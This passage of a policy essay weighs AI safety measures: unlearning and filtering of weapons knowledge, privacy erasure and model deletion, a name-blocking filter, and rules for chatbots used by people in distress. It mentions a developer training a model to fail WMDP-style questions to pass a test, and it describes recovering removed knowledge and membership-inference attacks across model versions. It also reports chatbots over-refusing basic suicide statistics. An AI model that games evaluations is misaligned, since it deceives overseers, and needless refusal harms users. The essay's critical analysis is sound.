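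Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right papers can therefore still ask the model to explain them. A vaccine researcher can do the same, so filtering hinders specialists less if they have access to the relevant papers. A filtered model with access to a search engine also needs further safeguards, because searches can bring such information into the prompt.

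The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But if the filter removes too much, the developer has to repeat the training, which takes far more computing. RMU is much easier to adjust, because Li and colleagues needed at most 500 small batches of text and could return to the original model if they disliked the result. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

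Leaving out dangerous data can also remove useful abilities. In 2025, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, which researchers study as a possible alternative to antibiotics. The exclusion worked in the sense that Evo 2 models the excluded viruses poorly, but this also makes it a poor tool for predicting how a human virus will mutate or for studying a viral disease of wheat.

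Evo 2 is an open-weight model, and the viral genomes left out of its training data are largely public. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training on viral sequences restored some of the lost ability, so the effect of filtering is not permanent either. The stronger result in *Deep Ignorance* concerns language models' knowledge of biological threats, and may not hold for a model that has to learn the patterns in a particular kind of DNA.

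In both cases, honest specialists bear most of the loss. How much they lose depends on how easily they can get the ability elsewhere. A well-equipped laboratory can train the model further on the viruses it studies, but a small one may lack the staff or computers. Nobody has publicly counted the projects that Evo 2's exclusion hindered.

### What would a removal law require?

Lawmakers may find removal attractive because it sounds final. A law that required developers to remove dangerous knowledge would have to define both the knowledge and what counts as removing it.

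In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge is difficult to remove because much of it is dual-use and a model can combine harmless facts into something harmful. If a law required removing only the dangerous conclusion, the model could still work it out from the remaining facts. Removing those facts too would take out large parts of ordinary biology and chemistry. Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can conflict with other safety measures. For example, a model that no longer recognises a dangerous substance might fail to warn someone who is about to mix it by accident.

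A regulator could avoid these questions by setting a maximum score on a test such as WMDP, much as China's guidance sets a minimum refusal rate. But a low score doesn't prove that a model has lost the dangerous knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that unlearning made the NPO model favour all four answer letters in a multiple-choice question less strongly. The model gave wrong answers because it had become bad at answering. A developer under pressure to pass could also train the model to pick wrong letters on questions that look like WMDP.

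China's second threshold suggests a partial remedy. A regulator could require a low score on dangerous questions and also limit the loss in related subjects, so that the test at least accounts for the harm to students and doctors. If the limits were a score of 35% on WMDP biology and a loss of five points in virology, all three of Li and colleagues' models would meet the first but fail the second, because they lost between 16 and 35 points in virology.

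Durability is harder to certify, because someone with more skill, more data or a newer technique may restore knowledge that an inspector could not. It can also depend on what users do to the model after release. Many people compress a model, storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In Fan and colleagues' tests, strong compression brought back much of the book text that NPO had suppressed but left the WMDP scores of both NPO and RMU almost unchanged. An inspector who tested only the uncompressed model would have missed the recovery of the book text.

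The clearest definition of removal would require the model to behave as if it had never seen the forbidden material. Checking this would require training a second model without the material, and a developer who paid for that might as well release the second model. A more practical rule would specify which recovery attempts a model must withstand, for how long, and how much ordinary knowledge it must keep. It would also give inspectors access to the model's parameters and need regular updates as recovery techniques improve. Meeting such a rule could show that restoring the knowledge takes a certain amount of work, but not that the knowledge is gone.

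Removal could also be used for purposes that have little to do with safety. Fan and colleagues warn that a robust removal method could suppress legitimate information and make a model's behaviour less transparent, and they recommend keeping records that auditors can check. Under China's refusal test, users can at least see when a model refuses. If a government required developers to remove knowledge of a massacre, users might get a confused answer and never learn that the knowledge had been deliberately removed.

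### The case for removal in open-weight models

Despite these problems, removal has one advantage over classifiers and refusals. Anyone who downloads a model can strip those safeguards away, but knowledge the developer removed from the parameters stays out until someone adds it back.

Restoring removed knowledge takes suitable data, computing power and some skill. A state weapons programme has all three, but an impulsive or inexperienced attacker may not. Li and colleagues similarly claim only that unlearning keeps attackers from misusing open models "out of the box". The benefit shrinks quickly if one person restores the knowledge and shares the model, since everyone else can then download it. Filtering that resists recovery for longer is therefore worth more than unlearning that a hobbyist can reverse.

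The benefit also depends on what other developers do. The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models in RefusalBench almost never refused openly harmful biology requests. If one of them is as capable as the model that lost its knowledge, attackers can switch to it, and the removal makes the model less useful to virologists while protecting almost nobody. Removal is most useful in the best open model available, and developers have to do it before release.

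The balance is less favourable in cybersecurity. If Z.ai had removed knowledge of attacks from GLM-5.2 before publishing it, Hugging Face's investigators would have lost their substitute for the hosted models that refused to help, but attackers could have kept using an older copy.

Biology offers a better chance of separating the two uses, and a single successful attack could do far more harm. Li and colleagues propose giving the public an unlearned model while approved researchers use the original on the developer's servers. The same arrangement could work for an open-weight release, with the developer publishing the filtered version and keeping a fuller one on its servers for verified virologists. The virologists would lose the privacy of running the fuller model on their own machines and would depend on the developer's approval.

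## Erasing personal data from a model

So far, developers have removed dangerous knowledge voluntarily, but some laws and government orders require them to erase personal data. These requirements are meant to prevent a model from revealing something private about a person or helping a company profit from data it had no right to use.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. For example, the organisation may have used the data unlawfully or may no longer need it. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

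Erasing a person from a database means deleting some rows, but whatever a model learned from one person's data is spread over parameters that also encode everything else. The European Data Protection Board coordinates the national privacy regulators, and its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting anyone's training data by any means that people are reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and they must consider people who have direct access to the model as well as those who type questions into a chatbot.

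If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. People can also ask for their unlawfully processed data to be deleted under Article 17 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board mentions unlearning and output filters mainly as extra measures that can strengthen a developer's case for using personal data. It doesn't settle whether either would satisfy an erasure request, or when one person's request would require a developer to retrain a model.

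Regulators did not settle these questions in 2026 either. In May, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give users accessible ways to correct and delete their personal information, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office obtained commitments from ten large developers. The rights it focused on included access to data and objection to its use but not erasure, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's report on its own work, also has a section on the right to object but none on erasure.

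In November, the Irish regulator got X to stop training models on data collected by its AI agent, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. This keeps the data out of future training but does not remove any data from a finished model. No regulator in these cases is reported to have ordered a developer to remove one person's data from a model's parameters.

### US orders to delete whole models

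In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete entire models. It accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. According to the FTC's website, the 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had 90 days to do so and confirmed in January 2022 that it had complied.

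Similar settlements followed. The FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and delete data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent, along with any algorithms derived from that data, according to Mondaq's *FTC orders company to delete algorithms*. The FTC also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms built on them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

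Deleting the whole model avoids the technical problem, because nobody has to find one person's influence among the parameters or prove that it is gone. But it also takes the model away from every honest user. That loss is small if the model only recognizes faces in a photo app, but it could be very large if millions of people rely on the model, as they might with a language model.

The FTC now seems less willing to demand deletion. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition, and the settlement required no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that, on the day of the settlement, commissioner Mark Meador said people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Clarifai then deleted three million photos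 and the models trained on them, about twelve years after receiving the photos, although no published order required it to. According to *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (Reuters, 2026), nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but some Democrats had criticised the settlement as too weak.

### How a deletion can reveal whose data it removed

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a hereditary disease, and one patient asks the hospital to delete hers. Anyone who can show that the old model was trained on her record learns her diagnosis. Researchers call this *membership inference*. The attacker must already have a copy of the record, and the attack reveals her diagnosis by linking her to the dataset, not by recovering the record's contents.

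Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, found that deleting a record from a model can make it easier for an attacker to learn that the record was in the training data. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories with a confidence score. Their attacker submits the same record to the model before and after a deletion and compares the two outputs. If the developer removed that record, the outputs tend to differ in a recognisable way.

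One type of classifier had memorised little about individuals, and an ordinary attack on the original model scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. An attack that compared the models from before and after the deletion scored 0.89 out of a possible 1. The patient's record was therefore safe until the hospital deleted it. This is a risk offset in Graham and Wiener's terms, because the same person faces more of the danger she wanted to escape. Even retraining the model from scratch without the record doesn't help, because the attacker exploits the difference that the record made.

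The attack requires access to both versions of the model, or saved answers from the old one. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old copy. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, an attacker needs to have asked about the right person before the deletion. The attack still worked when the developer removed several records at once or added new ones at the same time.

These classifiers were far simpler than a chatbot, and a chatbot's developer may change a great deal between two versions, so the 0.89 can't be applied to chatbots. But Chen and colleagues cite work by Brockschmidt and colleagues that found related leaks when comparing versions of language models, including after deletions. Comparing versions can also expose people who never asked for deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that comparing the two versions identified records still in the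 training data much better than existing attacks did.

Chen and colleagues stopped their attack by smoothing the model's confidence values or by publishing only its answer. Hiding all but the highest confidence value did not stop it. Publishing only the answer may no longer be enough, because *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a later attack that needs no confidence values.

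The most general defence is *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model. If a record barely affected the model, removing it reveals almost nothing about that record. However, the developer has to train the model this way from the start, and strong protection usually makes the model less accurate.

### When the most exposed people leave

Deleting some people's data can also expose others. Models memorise unusual records more than typical ones, so the people with the most unusual records are the easiest to identify. But removing those records may not leave everyone else fairly safe.

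Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested this with 50,000 small images of things such as animals and vehicles. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the collection and measured how often a membership attack succeeded on each image. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the rest and repeated the attack.

They set the attack to be very cautious, so that it wrongly accused only one in 10,000 images of having been in the training data. At that setting it identified 1.5% of the images that really had been. The 45,000 safer images had a rate of only 0.1%, and the researchers expected it to stay there after the removal. It rose to 0.6%. Converted into numbers of images, the result looks like this:

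| Images | Identifiable before the removal | Identifiable after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most exposed | About 705 | None, since they are gone |
| 45,000 others | About 45 | About 270 |
| Total | About 750 | About 270 |

The removal therefore reduced the total risk by almost two thirds, but made the remaining images six times as easy to identify. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the removal was partly a risk transfer from the people whose images were removed to the people whose images remained.

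This seems to happen because an image is unusual only in comparison with others. If two people in a photo collection have the same rare tattoo, removing one person's photos makes the other stand out more. Carlini and colleagues found support for this in ten of the newly exposed images. Removing only the 25 most influential neighbours of each caused more than half of the increase in exposure.

Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, had almost no effect. Ordinary erasure requests might therefore do little harm if they come from a cross-section of the public. The risk grows if people request deletion because they learned from an audit that they are exposed. Such an audit can also mislead people whose records test as safe, since those records may not be safe after a few similar records are removed. Someone who controlled the right records could even request their deletion to expose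 a particular person, which is a good reason to check who is making a request.

Both studies show that a privacy problem can arise in principle. Neither documents a case in which a real erasure request exposed anyone.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

Developers can also leave personal data in the model and block the output. At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to print the name "David Mayer". Willison (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Programmers using OpenAI's API could still get the names, so the block was a filter in the consumer apps and the data was still in the models.

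OpenAI said that its internal privacy tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" and that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. An update to the article in the AI Incident Database (2024) notes that OpenAI called the block on the name a glitch. OpenAI soon fixed it, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names remained blocked and that OpenAI would not explain why.

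Complaints probably led to some of these blocks. Willison notes that many of the people named had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, objected in 2023 to false claims the chatbot had made about him and, by Willison's account, settled with OpenAI out of court. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, and Zittrain is a law professor who has spoken about the right to be forgotten, but this doesn't prove that either asked for a block. Many users assumed that "David Mayer" meant the adventurer David Mayer de Rothschild, but ZME Science reports that he denied making any request.

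The filter matched only the text of a name, so it affected everyone who shared that name. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, estimates that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. According to the article, a website owner could also stop ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a blocked name in the page's text.

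The block also drew attention to the people it was presumably meant to protect. Users found the names by noticing where the chatbot failed, then speculated about what each person wanted to hide. The attack on deleted records similarly relies on a visible difference left by the protection.

### Removing data and suppressing output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output, and argues that policymakers often expect unlearning to achieve more than it can. An output filter doesn't protect the information if someone gets the model without the filter. Removing a person's records doesn't ensure that the model will stop producing information about them, because it may infer the same facts from other data or find them in a web search. Further training can also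 restore some of what unlearning appeared to remove, as it did with knowledge about weapons.

The measure a person needs depends on their complaint. If a company trained a model on stolen medical records, the patients have a strong claim to removal, since a filter would let the company keep benefiting from the theft and leave the data open to extraction. Hood's complaint was about a false claim that a chatbot invented, so the training data held no record of it to delete. Removing the accurate articles about him might even lead the model to guess more, whereas a filter can stop a false statement whatever its source.

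But a filter that blocks a full name is too crude for that purpose. A narrower filter could block only statements that connect the mayor with a crime, so people could still ask about his namesakes and his work in office. It would miss some falsehoods that the full-name filter catches. For a private fact such as a home address, the developer could block the address instead of the name, but it would then have to keep some record of the data it was asked to erase.

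The claimant's interest usually outweighs the inconvenience to others. A false accusation of a crime can lead to someone losing a job, while most people who run into a blocked name lose a few minutes and can use another chatbot. The case for blocking is weaker when other people share the name, because they run into the block repeatedly, and when the claimant is a public figure, because the block also prevents users from discussing that person's conduct. Those harms are a reason to use a more precise filter, with a notice that explains the interruption and a way for namesakes to complain.

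The privacy leaks are also a poor reason to refuse erasure. If the hospital keeps the patient's record, it continues to use her data against her wishes, and later versions of the model may reveal it anyway. The hospital can reduce the risk by leaving her record out of the next scheduled training, restricting access to the old version and withholding confidence values. It should also tell her that someone who saved the old model's answers might be able to work out that her record was in the training data.

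## Rules for chatbots used by people in distress

A safeguard that makes a chatbot end the conversation when someone mentions suicide may leave the person it is meant to protect without help. That is a more serious harm than the few minutes users usually lose to ChatGPT's filter on names. In 2025 and 2026, New York, California, Illinois and China adopted rules for chatbots that people use for company or comfort.

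### The deaths behind the rules

Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026) describes two of the lawsuits that drew lawmakers' attention. A Florida teenager died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented personas. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that the character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the case ended in a settlement. The other lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions that led a Connecticut man to kill his mother and himself. The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager, also says a chatbot played a role in his suicide. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, his death helped shape how American lawmakers think about the issue.

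A settlement leaves these allegations unproven. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. Lawmakers can require precautions without that proof, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is dangerous even if nobody knows how often it changes the outcome.

A chatbot can also harm a user without writing anything dangerous, if he relies on it so heavily that he withdraws from people who could help him. The American state laws mostly address dangerous messages, while China's rules also address dependence.

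Just Security cites a JAMA study from June, which found that nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice and that 91.7% of those users found the advice helpful. Advice can feel helpful and still be bad, and a survey is likely to miss the people whom bad advice harmed most. But the study roughly indicates how many people a general refusal would affect.

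### Referring a user to help and refusing to talk

When a user sends a suicidal message, a company can have its chatbot *refer* the user by giving the number of a crisis line and keep talking, *refuse* to discuss suicide, or end the conversation. A refusal can also be partial, since a chatbot that won't describe ways to die can still ask the user what happened that day.

| Law | In force from | What a company must do | Maximum or minimum sums |
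|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Not offer therapy by AI | Penalty up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user | Penalty up to $15,000 a day |
| California | January 2026 | Prevent suicide content and refer the user | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| China | 15 July 2026 | Comfort the user and, in clear danger, intervene and alert a contact | Fine up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

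*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to give users a notice that refers them to a crisis service. It doesn't require the chatbot to change the subject or stop. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

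The law covers a chatbot only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never asks emotional questions unprompted may fall outside the law, even if thousands of people confide in it.

California's SB 243 is harder to interpret. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", including a referral when a user expresses such thoughts. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, required a protocol for "addressing" what the user said. The final wording focuses more on what the chatbot says.

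A chatbot could probably comply with that duty and still continue a supportive conversation. But another clause requires operators to report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this implies that the chatbot should not discuss suicide at all. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* describes SB 243 as a duty to block conversations about suicide and self-harm. A cautious company may read it the same way, because people injured by a violation can sue and the law has no penalty for refusing too much.

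A chatbot safeguard for people in crisis may hurt users it correctly identifies, as well as those it flags by mistake. In a system that blocks hacking requests, by contrast, a correct block hinders an attacker, and only false positives hurt people the safeguard should protect. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, 1,000 of them with people at risk of suicide. A detector recognises 900 of those people and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or 9,990 conversations. If a flag adds a crisis number, 9,990 people see a notice they didn't need. If it ends the conversation, those people are cut off, and so are 900 people at risk. The first section's formula would count those 900 as successes, although some of them may be worse off.

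### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they review. They may not let it engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering empathy in a clinical or professional setting.

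The law is meant to keep patients from mistaking an untested product for a qualified therapist and getting bad treatment or postponing good treatment as a result. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), it also aims to protect the jobs of the state's mental health workers. These aims can conflict, because a patient who can't find or afford a therapist gains nothing from a rule that protects therapists from competition.

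The act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a general chatbot that makes no such claim is more likely to remain available than a product designed for treatment. People in Illinois who move from a specialised therapy app to a general chatbot could end up using a system that no clinician helped to design. It isn't known whether people have made this switch.

The act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". The ban appears to cover software that reads the messages patients send a psychologist between appointments and alerts her to signs of suicidal intent, even though New York requires companion apps to detect the same signs. If it does, patients at risk would lose a warning system because a professional is responsible for their care.

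### How chatbots answer questions about suicide

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, examined both errors. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinical experts graded them on five levels by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. For example, a question about national statistics is low risk and one about how to carry out a suicide is high risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and recorded which of the 9,000 responses answered directly.

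ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions and never directly answered very-high-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish the risk levels in between. ChatGPT directly answered some questions that McBain thought it should have treated as warning signs. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer any question about suicide, including requests for basic statistics. McBain suggested that Google might have gone too far.

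A safeguard can therefore refuse too much or too little. A student who asks for a suicide rate may get a refusal from one chatbot, while someone in danger gets usable information from another. A rule that measured only refusals would reward Gemini's behaviour. China's second threshold, which covers ordinary questions, is meant to prevent this. OpenAI's safe completions are aimed at the middle levels, where a partial answer may be better than a full one or a refusal.

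The study is limited by having only about six questions per risk level, although a hundred repetitions show how consistently a chatbot answers each one. A direct answer also isn't always harmful, and a refusal can be cold or kind. The models date from mid-2025, so their scores may not apply to current models.

Each test was also a single question, whereas the lawsuits concern relationships that lasted for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit, the company said ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. If that is accurate, he died even though the chatbot repeatedly did what a referral law requires. The family's complaint is about other things the chatbot told him. A referral doesn't make the rest of a conversation safe, so a company may need to combine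 it with a narrow refusal to provide suicide methods or encourage suicide.

### What happens after the hotline message

The RAND study graded the chatbots' answers but did not follow real users to learn whether, after a refusal, they called a crisis line, confided in a friend, tried another chatbot or hurt themselves. It therefore cannot show whether refusals protect people.

From July 2027, California's law requires operators to report each year how many referral notices they issued and what protocols they use. A rise in notices could mean that more users were in distress, that the app had grown or that its detector had become more sensitive. The reports will not count the people who used the crisis line number they received. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for outside audits and let companies report on themselves. The bill lost some of its support because of this and other changes,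 according to a California Legislature analysis that describes them.

A company could measure more without leaving anyone unprotected by randomly giving flagged users one of two responses that clinicians consider safe. For example, one response could offer a crisis number followed by a supportive conversation, and the other a crisis number with a short message that closes the subject. The company could then compare how many people in each group opened the link to the crisis service, came back the next day or agreed to answer questions a week later. Deaths would be too rare to compare in most trials. The results would be hardest to interpret for people who never came back, because some would have found help and others would be in greater danger.

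### Bringing in another person

China's regulators at first wanted a human to step in. According to Singer and Sheehan, the draft rules of December 2025 required a "manual takeover of the conversation" if a user clearly brought up self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger who suddenly appears in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

The final rules, issued in April 2026, no longer mention a takeover. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must promptly produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in mortal danger or facing a major financial loss, the company must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users must provide these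 contact details when they register.

A relative can go to the person's home and stay there, which no hotline can do. But a teenager's distress may be about the parent who gets the call, and an adult may have listed a partner who has since become violent. If users know that telling the chatbot they are in danger sets off a call, some will stop confiding in it, and neither the company nor the relative will find out. The same concern applies in the United States, where OpenAI may notify parents or, in rare cases, the police when a user is in acute distress, according to Just Security.

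A better handover would ask the user first, explain who will join and keep the chatbot available until that person arrives. Companies could skip asking when someone's life is in immediate danger. A large company could probably afford this. Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. If one in 10,000 needed a half-hour conversation each month, ByteDance would need 17,250 hours of staff time, or roughly 108 full-time workers. An app with 100,000 users would have only ten such conversations a month but would still need someone on duty day and night, which takes at least four or five people. Small companies could share a service, as long as users agreed to let it see their messages.

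### Replika and the sudden loss of a companion

Companies sometimes respond to pressure by withdrawing a function from all users. The best-known case is Replika, an app from the American company Luka that gives each user an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and the lack of effective age checks.

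Within days, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide. The Italian order applied to personal data in one country and did not require Luka to change how the app talked to adults elsewhere. The removal was the company's decision, and the timing alone doesn't establish how far the order caused it.

Users who had treated their Replika as a partner found that it now rejected their affection. Some described it as a different person with the same face. Moderators of the app's forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. At least by some users' accounts, a measure associated with protecting vulnerable people had distressed other vulnerable people. If the target was children's exposure to sexual content, this is a risk transformation in Graham and Wiener's terms, because different people suffered a different harm. In late March, Luka restored the function for people who had joined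 before February.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They compared forum posts from before and after the change, then tested their explanation in surveys and experiments. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn the old version and to value the new one less. In further studies, users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products.

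The posts are good evidence that real users were distressed, because these users were reacting to an actual loss. But users who were indifferent to the change had little reason to post, so the posts are a poor guide to how common the distress was. The experiments can better isolate the cause, but their participants only imagined a loss. Neither the posts nor the experiments show how users were doing a year later.

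### Character.AI and China's custom chatbots

Character.AI gave its users more warning. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. They could still use the app's other features, such as making videos and stories. No law required the ban, but the company was facing lawsuits and questions from regulators.

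China's shutdown affected adults too. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that in early July 2026, Doubao and Alibaba's chatbot Qwen were preparing to disable custom personas before the new rules took effect on 15 July. Tencent had already removed a similar function from its chatbot Yuanbao in June. Just Security says the shutdown came ten days after the notice. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* dates the notices to 3 June, which would have given users six weeks, but Yicai also reported the news only in July.

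| Withdrawal | Who lost the function | Warning | Did a law or order require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | Users worldwide | None | No |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat, 2025 | Users under 18 | 27 days, with daily limits | No |
| Custom personas on Doubao and Qwen, 2026 | Users of all ages | About ten days | Only in part |

The Chinese rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require a parent's consent before children under 14 use other human-like services. They don't ban companions for adults, but they forbid companies to flatter adult users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules exclude services without continuing emotional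 interaction, such as work assistants. A company could therefore avoid the rules most easily by keeping its assistant and deleting the personas.

Yicai reports that ByteDance and Alibaba cited uncertainty about the rules. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice gave the reason as "product adjustment", and quotes an industry observer who thought the companies wanted to spend less on a service that earned little. A fine of 200,000 yuan would mean almost nothing to ByteDance, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering a service. As with Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5, the companies met a government requirement by cutting off many people it did not cover.

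Some personas imitated users' dead relatives or partners. A user named Li told Fortune (2026) that losing her AI companion was like being "forced to be separated by our parents". Others protested over their chat histories, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026). Doubao let users view and export their conversations until 15 October, but this did not preserve the companions.

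The regulators' draft rules banned chatbots from imitating elderly users' relatives. The final rules dropped that ban and encourage companies to develop companions for the elderly. A widow who had recreated her husband as a chatbot on Doubao still lost that chatbot.

The benefit is uncertain because users can switch to other apps. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own app for talking to personas, and smaller companies' apps kept running. Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four characters, all of them tutors. But its privacy policy says only that the app "may" check ages, and children can register with an adult's identity number. Users who move to an app with weaker checks could be more exposed to the risk than before.

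### When grief is a sign of dependence

Supporters of these withdrawals can argue that a user for whom losing a chatbot feels like bereavement may have developed the very dependence the rules aim to prevent, and that waiting would deepen the attachment. Just Security mentions a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred to talk only to AI. It also reports that some parents of young children felt relieved by the shutdown.

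The argument is strongest for children, who have less experience of relationships and more to lose if a chatbot replaces their friends. It is weaker for adults, because grief shows that a person was attached, not that the attachment was harmful. People also grieve for pets and for colleagues who move away. Attachment to a chatbot may be harmful, or it may be one of the few comforts in a lonely person's life. The survey is also hard to interpret, because chatbots may make children lonely, but lonely children may also turn to chatbots.

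Researchers would have to look at the rest of a user's life to tell harmful dependence from attachment. They could ask whether people saw friends less after they began using a companion, and whether they saw friends more after losing it. The Chinese shutdown was a chance to find out, since it removed the personas from millions of people on a known date. But many moved to other apps, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix people who lost a companion with people who replaced one.

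Even if dependence is harmful, suddenly removing the function may be the wrong response. Most of the preventive benefit comes from protecting people who have not yet formed an attachment, which a company can do by closing the function to new users at once. Existing users could keep it for several months with falling time limits, a clear end date, a copy of their conversations and an offer of human support. The company might not need to end access at all for adults whose use seems harmless. Luka later did something similar when it restored the old function only for people who had used the app before the change.

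China's rules require advance notice when a service ends but set no minimum period, and they allow a later announcement if advance notice is impossible. A fixed minimum would give users time to prepare. Character.AI's declining limits are closer to a gradual withdrawal, but the company did not publish a comparison with users who lost access overnight, so it is unclear whether the limits reduced distress. A company could test whether more time helps by giving some users two weeks and others three months before access ends, then asking both groups on the same later date how they are coping.

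Gradual withdrawal isn't suitable for every danger. If a persona has begun encouraging users to hurt themselves, the company should switch it off immediately, because each extra day exposes users to the harm the rules exist to prevent. China's rules rightly require companies to restrict or suspend a service that poses a major safety risk. The company should leave another channel open, so that a user who writes to the persona that night gets an explanation and a way to reach a human.

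## What safety mandates did in cars, aircraft and medicine

Nobody has counted how many people the new chatbot rules have protected or harmed, but the effects of some older safety measures are much better documented. US officials investigated the deaths that air bags caused and estimated the lives they saved, and economists tracked overdoses after a drug company made its painkiller harder to misuse.

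### Air bags and the people the crash test left out

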